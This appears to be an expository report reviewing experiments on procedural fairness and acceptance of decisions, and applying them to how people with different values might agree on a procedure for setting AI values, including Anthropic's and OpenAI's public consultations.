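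An experiment with 215 Gothenburg high school students shows how easily a researcher could miss this. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, gave 12 classes about $15 per student to donate or keep. Some classes decided by secret ballot, while in others the teacher decided. Half of the classes in each group discussed the question first. Afterwards the students rated how fair the process had been, from 1 to 7:

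| | Class voted | Teacher decided |
|---|---|---|
| With a discussion | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Without a discussion | 6.0 | 3.6 |

With controls included, voting raised judged fairness by 2.3 points without a discussion and by 1.2 points with one. Getting the preferred decision raised it by 1.2 points. Discussion raised it by about 0.8 points when the teacher decided but made no significant difference when the class voted. Students seemed to like both voting and discussion because they felt they had some influence. They didn't think either produced a better decision.

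Persson and colleagues' evidence suggests that procedure matters at least as much as outcome for judged fairness, the only response they measured. The larger article appears to include the same students, because the numbers of classes and participants match, and it also reports whether they accepted the decision. Voting raised judged fairness by 0.27 on the scale from 0 to 1, but acceptance fell by a statistically insignificant 0.04. Discussion before the teacher's decision raised judged fairness by 0.17 and acceptance by only 0.015. Getting the decision they wanted raised students' acceptance by 0.26.

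Only three classes used each version of the procedure, so one unusual class could affect the results a good deal. But the two measures differ in the same way as in the larger set of experiments. This difference also explains how advocates of fair procedures and their critics can both cite good data. Advocates mostly measure what people think of a process, while critics measure whether people will accept its outcome.

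### Other countries, other decisions

Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, ran two survey experiments on the general population. Respondents found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen had expected both to make a decision more legitimate. He takes the results as support for "stealth democracy", the idea that citizens would rather not be involved in most decisions.

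*A matter of life or death* (Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä, 2019) examined a decision that Finland's parliament was about to make on legalising euthanasia, after more than 63,000 people had signed a citizens' initiative. The researchers surveyed 1,243 Finns in December 2017, while a committee was holding hearings on the initiative. They varied who took part in the decision, whether the recommendation matched the respondent's own view, and whether it came with arguments.

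The outcome mattered most to how legitimate people thought the decision was. Involving experts also helped, and involving ordinary citizens helped somewhat. Giving reasons didn't help and may have done harm by widening the gap between people who got the recommendation they wanted and people who didn't. Someone who reads arguments for a decision they oppose may see them as campaigning for the other side.

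This conflicts with *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, which found that explanations strongly affected judged fairness and people's responses, and helped more when the outcome was bad. The type of explanation may account for the difference. The meta-analysis found that excuses, which point to circumstances the authority couldn't control, worked better than justifications, which defend the decision as right. The Finnish respondents read justifications on a moral question where many people would never agree that the other side was right. A government can explain that it had no money for a new school, but it has no comparable excuse for allowing or forbidding euthanasia.

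The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that whether a procedure seems fair matters little to people with a strong moral conviction about the outcome, although Tyler has disputed this. Survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, which Esaiasson and colleagues consider the closest to their own, found that procedures made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Both claims suggest that a fair procedure helps least when people care strongly about the issue, which is when its help is most wanted.

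Esaiasson and Öhberg (2020), in *The moment you decide, you divide*, found that politicians show the same bias as citizens when judging procedures, even though they work with procedures every day and lose votes regularly. A politician who calls a process fair may therefore also be reacting to its result. Outcomes seem to matter most even when no human makes the decision. In an experiment by Christina Pfeuffer, in which AI systems allocated resources, outcome favorability was the strongest single predictor of both judged fairness and acceptance.

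### When people expect the decision-maker to be biased

The effects described so far all come after a decision. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, examined what people expect beforehand when the person deciding belongs to another group. In their first experiment, 128 Swedish university students imagined working in the Blue department of a company. A manager from the Red department had to choose either them or a Red colleague to lead an important project. Some participants read that the manager often favoured Red employees, and others read that he never did. The researchers also varied whether the two candidates could argue their case and who got the job.

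When the manager had a reputation for being unbiased, the chance to argue raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.6 on a seven-point scale. When he had a reputation for bias, acceptance was 6.4 without that chance and 6.0 with it, a difference that wasn't significant. This may be because arguing before a biased manager seems like a formality.

The second experiment used a real decision. Another 128 students did a counting task on a computer, and a supervisor who supposedly had a different way of thinking decided which of two workers would receive a bonus. When students were told that previous participants had rated the supervisor as unbiased, they were less inclined to protest if he had asked for their opinion (3.0) than if he had refused to hear it (4.4). When he had a reputation for bias, asking made almost no difference (3.6 against 3.8).

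Losing the bonus made students 0.7 points more inclined to protest against a supposedly biased supervisor, but not against an unbiased one. This finding is the weaker of the two, because it was only marginally significant and each version of the experiment had about 16 people. But it suggests a reason for losers' anger other than self-interest. People who expect bias may see a bad result as confirming it, and object because they think the result was unfair.

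In *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities*, Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015) report five studies of employees. Those who trusted their managers reacted especially badly only when both the process and the outcome were bad. Those who distrusted their managers reacted especially well only when both were good. Apparently, a trusted authority can avoid a bad reaction with either a good process or a good outcome, while a distrusted one needs both to get a good reaction.

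Many real disputes begin with this kind of distrust. A better counting procedure may do little to reassure Republicans who think the Democratic officials running it rig mail ballots. This may be why it matters so much who conducts an election audit.

Ståhl and colleagues told participants directly about the authority's reputation, so they didn't test whether people expect bias from an authority just because it belongs to the other group. They recommend that authorities give truthful evidence that they are unbiased. This is sensible advice for an authority with a good record, but it may be hard to follow when the two sides disagree about the record.

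### An experiment in which the procedure mattered more

A Portuguese experiment used almost the same model as the Swedish ones and got the opposite result. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, surveyed 939 people online before the 2017 local elections. Participants imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring neglected historic buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. In every version, the mayor chose accessibility. The researchers varied whether he held an open meeting or decided in private, whether he consulted independent experts or only members of his own party, and whether he published the documents in advance.

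Participants rated their satisfaction with the city council. On a standardized scale, a fair procedure raised satisfaction by 0.37 to 0.48, and getting the preferred investment raised it by about 0.20. The results for voting intentions were similar. The outcome effect was thus about half as large as the procedure effect, whereas in most of the Swedish experiments it was well over twice as large.

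Several differences between the studies could explain this. The Portuguese participants rated the politicians, not the decision, and a closed meeting reveals more about a mayor than a decision about ramps does. Ståhl and colleagues found the same difference within one experiment, where the chance to speak improved people's opinion of the manager whatever his reputation but raised acceptance only if he seemed unbiased. The stakes were also low, since few people would be angry about either investment. Because the decision never changed, the "winners" were the people who preferred accessibility, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

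Experiments on whether a fair procedure narrows the gap between winners and losers have also had mixed results. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld's 1996 review found many studies in which the outcome mattered less when the process was fair, which means a negative *i* in the equation at the start of this section. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign of this effect. In Portugal it appeared clearly only when the researchers varied openness about documents. Fair procedures may narrow the gap at work, where people deal with the same managers for years, and do less in politics, where a decision affects everybody at once and citizens rarely meet the people who made it.

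### What years of fair treatment might do

The best evidence from a real dispute comes from the Swedish coast. In the 1990s and 2000s, the national rail authority was building a faster line between Malmö and Gothenburg, and residents of towns along the route fought it over noise, danger and the loss of land. Grimes surveyed people in seven of these communities in 2000 and again in 2002, and published the main results in *Organizing consent* (2006).

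She followed the same people over time to examine whether judged fairness or trust in the rail authority came first. She estimated whether judged fairness in 2000 predicted trust in 2002 among people who had trusted the authority equally in 2000, and whether trust predicted later judgments of fairness in the same way. She controlled for how people thought the railway would affect them and their town, and for their trust in politicians. Judged fairness affected both trust in the authority and willingness to accept the decision, including among people the railway would harm and people who had taken no part in the dispute.

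Residents also cared more about whether the authority had explained its choices than about how much influence they had. This fits Arnesen's finding that influence matters little, but is hard to reconcile with the Finnish finding that justifications don't help. A two-year dialogue about a railway may work better than a one-paragraph justification about euthanasia.

Grimes studied a real decision that burdened the people living with it, which a vignette cannot reproduce. But she measured how fair people thought the procedure was, and the Swedish experiments show that people judge a procedure to be fairer when they like the result. Her controls correct for this only as far as people's answers captured it. The rail authority also funded her research. Christensen and colleagues cite another panel study, on the reorganisation of a local school system, in which the importance people placed on getting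 the right outcome limited the benefit of a responsive process.

The main reply to the experiments is that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the years even if they don't make people accept any particular decision, a point Esaiasson and colleagues concede. A vignette about one decision would miss this effect, just as experiments on one court ruling could miss the slow loss of legitimacy that Davis and Hitt describe.

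The national experiment suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose people live through many decisions like the one on begging, and their trust in the authority settles at the average of their fairness judgments. Someone who wins half of the decisions would then trust it 0.13 more (half of 0.258) than someone who always loses. Holding referendums instead of council votes would raise everybody's trust by 0.12. Someone who always lost in referendums would therefore trust the authority about as much as someone who won half the time in council votes.

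This would be impressive for a procedure, but it assumes that trust depends on how fair people judge the procedure to be. If trust depends on acceptance instead, the figures are 0.21 for winning half the time and 0.02 for the referendums, and the procedure makes up for almost nothing. Grimes's results give some reason to prefer the first assumption. Even then, people who always lose would trust the authority less than their neighbours who sometimes win.

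### Removing an unfair procedure

Most of the Swedish experiments compare one reasonable procedure with another, such as a council vote with a referendum. They show, as Esaiasson and colleagues conclude, that governments gain little by improving a decent procedure, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of replacing a bad one.

One of the classroom experiments did include a plainly unfair procedure. In some classes, the experimenters sided with the losers after the vote and made everyone vote again. Students in the classes with a fair vote were more willing to accept the decision, by 0.135. This was the largest procedure effect in the nine classroom experiments and more than half the outcome effect of 0.249. The Portuguese experiment, in which the procedure mattered more than the result, also compared good conduct with conduct that most people would call wrong.

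Consulting interest groups can make decisions seem more legitimate, but the benefit is smaller when people can see that some types of group took part much more than others. *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022) found this in survey experiments in Britain, the United States and Germany.

People therefore seem to react more to an obvious abuse than to a refinement. For example, the Swedish researchers found no significant difference, even in judged fairness, between secret and open ballots in a classroom, or between calm and spiteful debate before a referendum. This suggests removing whatever the losing side could point to as cheating, and not expecting much from further improvements.

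### The effects side by side

The size of the outcome effect depends partly on whether the decision is real. It averaged 0.39 across the 18 Swedish vignettes and 0.21 across the nine classroom experiments, where the decisions were real. The difference is clearer still for the choice between charity and a celebration, where the effect was about 0.5 when students only imagined the decision. Ståhl and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated how much an outcome would affect them. The procedure's effect on acceptance was also smaller in the classrooms, at 0.02 compared with 0.05 in the vignettes, so the more realistic experiments don't strengthen the case that fair procedures make people accept decisions.

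The table gives each study's effects on that study's own scale, so you can compare the two numbers within a row but not numbers in different rows. Multiplying the Swedish effects by six converts them from the 0-to-1 scale to points on the original seven-point scale.

| Study and design | What people rated | Effect of procedure | Effect of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esaiasson and colleagues, average of 27 experiments | Acceptance (0 to 1) | 0.04 | 0.33 |
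| The same 27 experiments | Judged fairness (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Esaiasson and colleagues, national sample of 1,001, referendum or council | Acceptance (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| The same national sample | Judged fairness (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Persson and colleagues, 215 students, class vote or teacher | Judged fairness (1 to 7) | 1.2 to 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Ståhl and colleagues, 128 students, hearing or none | Acceptance (1 to 7) | 0.7 if unbiased, −0.4 if biased | 0.4 |
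| Magalhães and Abril, 939 people, fair or unfair mayor | Satisfaction with the council (standardized) | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.20 |
| Arnesen, two population surveys, influence or none | Acceptance | Generally none | Large |

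## Can people who disagree about values agree on a procedure for setting an AI's values?

People disagree about how AI systems should behave. For example, an AI assistant that shops for a family could buy whatever meat they ask for or refuse for the animals' sake. One popular proposal is that people can agree on a fair way to decide without first settling such disagreements. The Swedish experiments are discouraging, since participants' acceptance of a decision depended much more on the result than on the procedure. But those participants were reacting to decisions somebody had already made, while the proposal asks people to choose a procedure together beforehand.

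### The case for agreeing on a process

Gabriel (2020) gives the main argument for this proposal in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Alignment means making AI systems act according to human values, and Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, asks how to choose those values.

Gabriel concludes that the central task is to find "fair processes for determining which values to encode", rather than to find the correct moral theory and build it into the AI. He doubts that any existing theory is entirely correct, because each one either has conclusions that seem clearly wrong in some cases or leaves too many cases open. Even someone who had found the right theory couldn't convince everybody else. Gabriel takes this point from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people have different beliefs about value and that evidence and argument alone won't make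 them agree. Building an AI on one theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

He considers several ways to choose principles. Developers could look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. They could ask which principles people would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, a thought experiment Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Or people could discuss the principles and vote on them.

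Gabriel admits that each has problems. Most people accept a right not to be harmed, but it gives an AI little guidance when no harm is at stake. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. To hold a vote, people would have to decide how to vote and whether to represent individuals or states. He concedes that this brings "the prospect of regress", because they would need a procedure for choosing the procedure. He doesn't think this rules out a vote, since people could still compare the options in public debate, and no voting system will ever be perfect.

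Later writers have developed the idea. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, argues that the common aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance and rests on the wrong kind of justification. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats alignment as a problem of how government can be justified among people who disagree, and takes their preferences as evidence but not as the final standard.

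### Why the disagreement may come back

In his 1999 book *Law and Disagreement*, which is about legislatures and courts, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people disagree about justice and rights, and also about who should have the authority to settle those disputes. They can't choose the procedure that gives the best results, because they disagree about which results are best. They also can't simply apply principles about good procedures, because they disagree about those principles too.

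This could happen with the AI shopping assistant. Animal advocates might want a panel of moral philosophers to decide, because they expect philosophers to take animals seriously. Meat eaters might want a public vote, because they expect to win it. If both camps judge the procedures only by the results they expect, they will disagree about the procedure for the same reason they disagree about meat.

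In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) says that a decision procedure has to "settle, not reignite" the dispute that made it necessary. People on both sides therefore need reasons for the procedure that they can share. Some reasons are process-related and hold whatever the result, such as everyone's right to an equal say. Outcome-related reasons are riskier because the two sides may not share them. If a procedure is likely to permit abortion, that won't persuade opponents of abortion to accept it, though both sides might accept a procedure because it is likely to find the truth, whatever that turns out to be.

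This last reason only works for people who have some doubt. Somebody who is certain that eating meat is wrong will think the procedure most likely to find the truth is the one most likely to condemn eating meat.

### Two reasons for liking a procedure

A simple model shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that a person rates a procedure like this:

*rating = a × quality + b × expected favorability*

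Quality is how good the procedure is apart from its results, and expected favorability is how closely the person expects the result to match what they want. Both run from 0 to 1. The weights *a* and *b* show how much the person cares about each.

If *b* is zero, people care only about quality, and Gabriel's proposal faces no difficulty from expected results. If *a* is zero, people care only about what they will get, and the original disagreement returns in full. Most people are probably somewhere in between. They will prefer a better procedure that serves them worse only if:

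*a × (gain in quality) > b × (loss in expected favorability)*

Suppose a public vote scores 0.3 higher on quality than the panel of philosophers, but animal advocates expect it to serve them 0.2 worse. They prefer the vote only if 0.3*a* is greater than 0.2*b*, so *b*/*a* must be below 1.5. An advocate who gives quality and the result equal weight therefore prefers the vote, while one who gives the result twice as much weight prefers the panel.

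The 27 Swedish experiments don't show whether the advocates would prefer the vote or the panel, because they don't measure *a* directly. They found average effects on acceptance of 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The ratio of these effects is about 8, which would make agreement look hopeless if it were *b*/*a*. But in this model, 0.04 is *a* multiplied by the difference in quality between the procedures that the researchers compared, and nobody knows how large that difference was. If it was 0.1, then *a* is 0.4 and *b*/*a* is about 0.8, so the advocates would prefer the vote. If it was 0.5, then *a* is 0.08 and *b*/*a* is about 4, so they would prefer the panel.

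The outcome effect doesn't measure *b* either, because the participants already knew the result. It measures how people react to winning or losing, not how much a chance of winning matters to them when they choose a procedure. The participants also rated how willing they were to accept a decision, rather than choosing between two procedures. An experiment that offered people that choice, and varied both the quality of the procedures and the participants' chances of winning, would come much closer to measuring *b*/*a*.

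### Disagreement about quality

In the model so far, both camps agree on which procedure is better, but they may not. An animal advocate could sincerely believe that moral questions need expertise and that the panel is the better procedure. The advocate would then see no gain in quality from the vote and reject it even if *b* is zero. So people can fail to agree on a procedure without being selfish or biased.

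Some disagreements about the quality of a procedure would also have large effects on the result. In a worldwide vote on AI values, one vote per person would give India and China about a third of the votes between them, while one vote per country would give them about 1%. The first rule treats people equally and the second treats countries equally, and a person's view of which is fairer may depend on where they live.

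In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out that any democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, for example that everybody's vote should count equally. Some people affected by the AI may reasonably reject those assumptions, and a procedure without a justification can't justify its results. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem and think supporters of democratic alignment have to answer it, though they don't consider it a decisive objection.

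Christiano, in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, made the same kind of objection to Waldron. If people disagree at every level, and every disagreement must be resolved by a higher procedure, the search for a procedure never ends. Waldron replies that Christiano hasn't shown this regress to be harmful. People need a procedure in any case, and some considerations, such as fairness and having a voice, come up only when they discuss procedures. So two people who will never agree about whether it is wrong to eat meat might still agree on voting as a procedure.

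That is true, but it leaves open what to do when they disagree about voting too. Waldron's practical suggestion in *Law and Disagreement* is that people use the procedure they are "stuck with for the time being". For legislation in a democracy, that is majority voting by elected representatives, but for AI values it is mostly a decision by the company that builds the system, the arrangement Gabriel's proposal was meant to replace.

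Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that Waldron can't hold all of his views at once. Waldron appears to believe that:

- decisions made by a fair majority vote have authority over everyone;
- people can reasonably disagree with any view about fairness or legitimacy;
- nobody may have power over others on grounds that those people can reasonably reject.

If people can reasonably reject any view, they can reasonably reject majority voting, and then no government has any authority. Estlund responds by limiting what counts as reasonable disagreement, and Christiano also doubts that Waldron should count so much disagreement as reasonable. A citizen who rejects every arrangement that doesn't make him king clearly doesn't deserve a veto. The person in the model with *a* = 0 is much like this citizen, and a theory of legitimacy can ignore both. But anyone who has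 to make a procedure work can't ignore such people if they are numerous and powerful enough to obstruct it.

Estlund also doubts that people want only fairness from a procedure. A coin toss is perfectly fair to both sides, yet nobody thinks a country should make its laws that way. He takes this to show that people also value a procedure's tendency to make good decisions. Some concern with results is therefore legitimate and belongs under quality, but it is hard to tell apart from a wish to win.

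### Agreeing without getting the preferred procedure

People often agree to things that aren't their first choice, so the condition for preferring a procedure is stricter than for accepting it. Waldron says that people need political procedures when they disagree about what to do but would still rather act together than separately. In *The Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi stresses that this willingness is fragile and needs continual support.

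Suppose that the advocates and the meat eaters both have *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and that the company will decide alone if they can't agree. All the numbers are invented:

| Procedure | Quality | Expected favorability, advocates | Expected favorability, meat eaters | Advocates' rating | Meat eaters' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of philosophers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Public vote | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
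| Company decides alone | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The advocates prefer the panel and the meat eaters prefer the vote, which seems to support the objection, but both camps rate either procedure far above leaving the decision to the company. Each camp would therefore accept the other's choice if it couldn't get its own. They still have to bargain over which procedure to use, but neither has a reason to abandon the negotiation.

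Some people would refuse to take part, though. Waldron (2006), in *Disagreement and Response*, gives the example of John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. Brown might have cooperated with his fellow citizens on many questions, but he would rather act alone than accept their decision on slavery. Other opponents of slavery went along with that decision. People who see AI's treatment of animals or religion as Brown saw slavery won't agree to any procedure that might go against them. This fits Linda Skitka's view that fair procedures matter little to people with strong moral convictions.

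### Agreeing before the result is known

Most evidence about the winner-loser gap was collected after a result, so it can't show that losers would have rejected the procedure beforehand. For example, the disappointment of National voters in New Zealand doesn't mean they objected to the electoral system when the campaign began.

People sometimes judge rules in advance by who will benefit. Some Turkish voters changed their views when they learned more about their side's chances of holding the new presidency, though most did not. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that *b* is above zero before a result. People who can't tell which side a procedure will favour should find it easier to agree.

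Agreeing on a procedure beforehand may not be enough by Gabriel's standard, because he wants principles that people continue to endorse once they have seen them in practice. If a group accepts a public vote on AI values and then turns against the values it produces, those values would fail this test. The group's earlier agreement still counts for something, since others can fairly point out that it accepted the rules, but it doesn't give the values lasting support.

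### When the AI does the enforcing

Another reply is that dissatisfied losers may still comply, as most election losers do while they can expect to win later. But an AI system changes what compliance involves, because it can carry out a decision without the losers' help. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of a self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed. Because the car limits the speed itself instead of ordering the driver to slow down, the driver has no chance to disobey.

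A procedure for setting AI values could therefore work even if many people rejected it, which makes it more practical but not more legitimate. Estlund distinguishes people's duty to obey a law from the state's right to enforce it. Replying to an earlier version of Estlund's criticism, Waldron proposed that only the duty to obey depends on justifying the law to each person, so the state could enforce a majority's decision on people who reasonably reject majority voting. Estlund answers that the state could then skip the vote and enforce whatever laws are best.

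By the same reasoning, if it is acceptable to impose values on people who reasonably reject the procedure, an AI company could encode the values it thinks correct without consulting anybody. Supporters of a fair process need the losers to have some reason to accept the result, and enforcement by an AI doesn't give them one.

In practice, a procedure for setting an AI's values depends most on the consent of the few powerful companies and governments that can build AI systems. If one of them loses the vote, it might train a system with its own values, and no procedure among users could stop it.

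### Sharing power instead of choosing a winner

A procedure can also reduce how much the losing side loses. In the worked case, the advocates accept the better procedure if *b*/*a* is below 1.5. If the vote also guaranteed them some influence, so that they expected to lose 0.1 instead of 0.2, the limit would rise to 3. Comparisons between countries give this some support, since losers tend to be more satisfied where parties share power.

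One way to share power over AI is to have several systems with different values. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an assistant that refuses to buy meat is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket if its users can easily use another assistant or go to the shop themselves. But if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop, its values become hard to refuse. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems whose values are too similar.

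Letting each user decide works best where an AI's behaviour mainly affects that user. It doesn't work for decisions that affect other people, such as whether an AI should help someone build a weapon, because one permissive system would be enough to cause the harm. Animal advocates would include eating meat among those decisions, since they think it harms animals. So people will also disagree about which questions each user may decide alone.

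Groups can also share authority over a single system. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) defines procedural pluralism as shared power over how developers frame the problem, combine people's views, test the system and revise it, including a right to appeal. Affected groups might also have a veto. Chance could help too. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's proposal, argues that people's claims deserve respect in proportion to their strength, so that a weaker claim sometimes prevails.

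Power sharing makes a procedure easier for the minority to accept but harder for the majority, which also has to agree to it. Suppose that 60% of people want one set of values and 40% want another. Under majority voting, the larger camp expects a favorability of 1 and the smaller camp expects 0. Under a lottery weighted by the size of each camp, they expect 0.6 and 0.4, so the majority loses 0.4 and the minority gains 0.4. If the lottery scores 0.3 higher on quality, the majority prefers it only if *b*/*a* is below 0.75, a stricter condition than before.

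A procedure can also hide the dispute over values. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people with deep disagreements could agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to regulate an AI, and that adding to it would again impose somebody's values. *Justice After Identity* warns that AI models may write polished compromises where people still disagree, and so avoid deciding whose interests must give way. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds that developers tend to want a product to answer consistently, which encourages them to smooth over differences.

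### One decision or many

People who lose an election can try again at the next one. Whether people who lose a decision about an AI's values get another chance depends on whether the procedure lets people set the values only once or revise them with each new generation of systems.

Suppose a developer will train ten generations of AI, and a camp has a 30% chance of winning any vote on the AI's values. If a single vote settles all ten generations, the camp's values will be used in 10 × 0.3 = 3 of them on average. If each generation gets a new vote, the average is also 3. In the two-term model, revision therefore doesn't affect whether the camp agrees to the procedure beforehand, unless revision improves the procedure's quality or the camp especially fears a permanent defeat.

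After losing the first vote, a camp can expect its values in none of the nine remaining generations if that vote is final, and in 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 of them if each generation gets a new vote. Regular revision gives losers a reason to keep accepting the procedure, as future elections do.

Winners have the opposite incentive. A camp that has just won a vote and has a 70% chance of winning each later one can expect its values to be used in an average of 6.3 of the nine remaining generations if voting continues, and in all nine if it stops. It may therefore try to make its victory permanent, so a revisable procedure depends on winners allowing further votes as well as on losers accepting the results.

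Revision also does little for a camp that almost always loses. A camp with a 2% chance of winning each vote can expect its values in only 0.18 of the nine remaining generations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that even a transparent process can't make results legitimate if they keep going against one group for a long time. That camp would need a share of the power or some protection from the majority.

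Gabriel gives a reason for revision that both camps could accept. People in the past approved of serious injustices, and people today may be making similar mistakes, so he thinks it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a long-standing concern that technology can lock in values and relationships of authority in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). In the model, the chance to correct mistakes raises a procedure's quality without obviously favouring either side.

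The strongest argument against making everything revisable is that a later majority could remove protections that a minority depends on. Permanent limits on what an AI may do would work much like a bill of rights. Waldron opposes giving courts the final word on rights because it takes disputed questions away from ordinary citizens and their representatives. But a minority that expects to lose most votes may reasonably want some questions kept out of majority votes. The two camps would then have to agree on which limits to make permanent, and a limit on harming animals would restart their original argument.

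Revising an AI's values may also be harder than changing a law. Gabriel questions what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can work out how to give an AI values and then give it any values they like. The training method may make some values easier to build in than others. An AI that millions of people consult could also influence their opinions before the next vote, which would give the current values an advantage that an election winner doesn't normally have.

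Losers also need to be able to check that developers have carried out the decision. After an election, officials can recount paper ballots. LaCroix points out that even if everybody agreed on a fair process, developers might translate the chosen values into training imperfectly, and outsiders might know too little about the system to notice. He therefore regards a fair process as one part of continuing oversight, in which people can inspect, contest and correct an AI's behaviour. Without that oversight, neither the losers nor the winners could tell whether the AI was following the agreed values or the company's own.

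## Evidence from public consultations on AI values and from trust in AI rules

AI companies have already run a few value-setting procedures with members of the public, which can be compared with the hypothetical votes and panels in the previous section. To find out whether losers accept such a procedure, researchers would need to know which participants got the values they wanted and how fair each side thought the process was. The companies have published a good deal about the values participants chose but very little about how fair participants thought the process was. Some of the closest evidence about losers comes from related questions, such as how people judge an algorithm that has turned them down.

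### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles for choosing between possible responses. The company compiled its own from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, then let the public write another. They believe this produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

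The researchers worked with a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

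Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. Here there were two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers didn't simply pick the statements with the most support. They scored each statement by how likely a random member of each group was to agree with it:

*consensus score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)*

Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. More than half of the real statements scored below the cut-off.

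*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern everybody. That is truer for small minorities than for the two opinion groups. A statement could reach a score of 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it, so either group could block what the other wanted. But if 5% of participants, spread evenly across both groups, objected to a statement that everyone else accepted, it would still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. A small religious minority could lose every vote this way.

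Most of the statements were not very divisive. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly agreement and disagreement were split, from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, which means about 88% on one side if nobody passes. They conclude that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. The wording probably helped, though, because people can vote for choosing the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible" and still disagree about which response that is. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, so participants never had to.

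The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, for example for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

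On political questions, the public constitution didn't bring the model closer to one ideology than to another. The model's answers were two to three points less like those of every political group, apparently because it refused to give opinions more often. On that test, no political camp gained while another lost, and the people who did lose were those who wanted a principle that too many others rejected.

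Huang and colleagues cite Gabriel's argument for fair processes, and suggest that people who disagree about the principles may still be happy with the results of a fair process. Their experiment didn't test this. The web page had a feedback form, but they report results only on the statements, the constitutions and the models, not on how participants rated the process. A study that tested it would be fairly easy to run, because the votes are public and researchers could calculate what share of the adopted principles each participant had agreed with. They would also need to ask participants, before and after the result, how fair the process was.

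### When the company decides what to adopt

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, so that the researchers could see where the rankings differed.

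People agreed with this model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's participants were judging particular answers, which may be why they disagreed about topics that had not come up with Anthropic's general statements. The 80% figure is rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, the Spec leaves room for interpretation and the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules.

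A participant's preference had to pass two screenings to change the Spec. The researchers focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements for later work. Company staff then weighed each proposal against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that participants could not see. Proposals to change the most basic rules were the least likely to succeed.

The AI consultancy OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and the news site LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarize the results of this process. OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because of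 the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI was already open to that in principle but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

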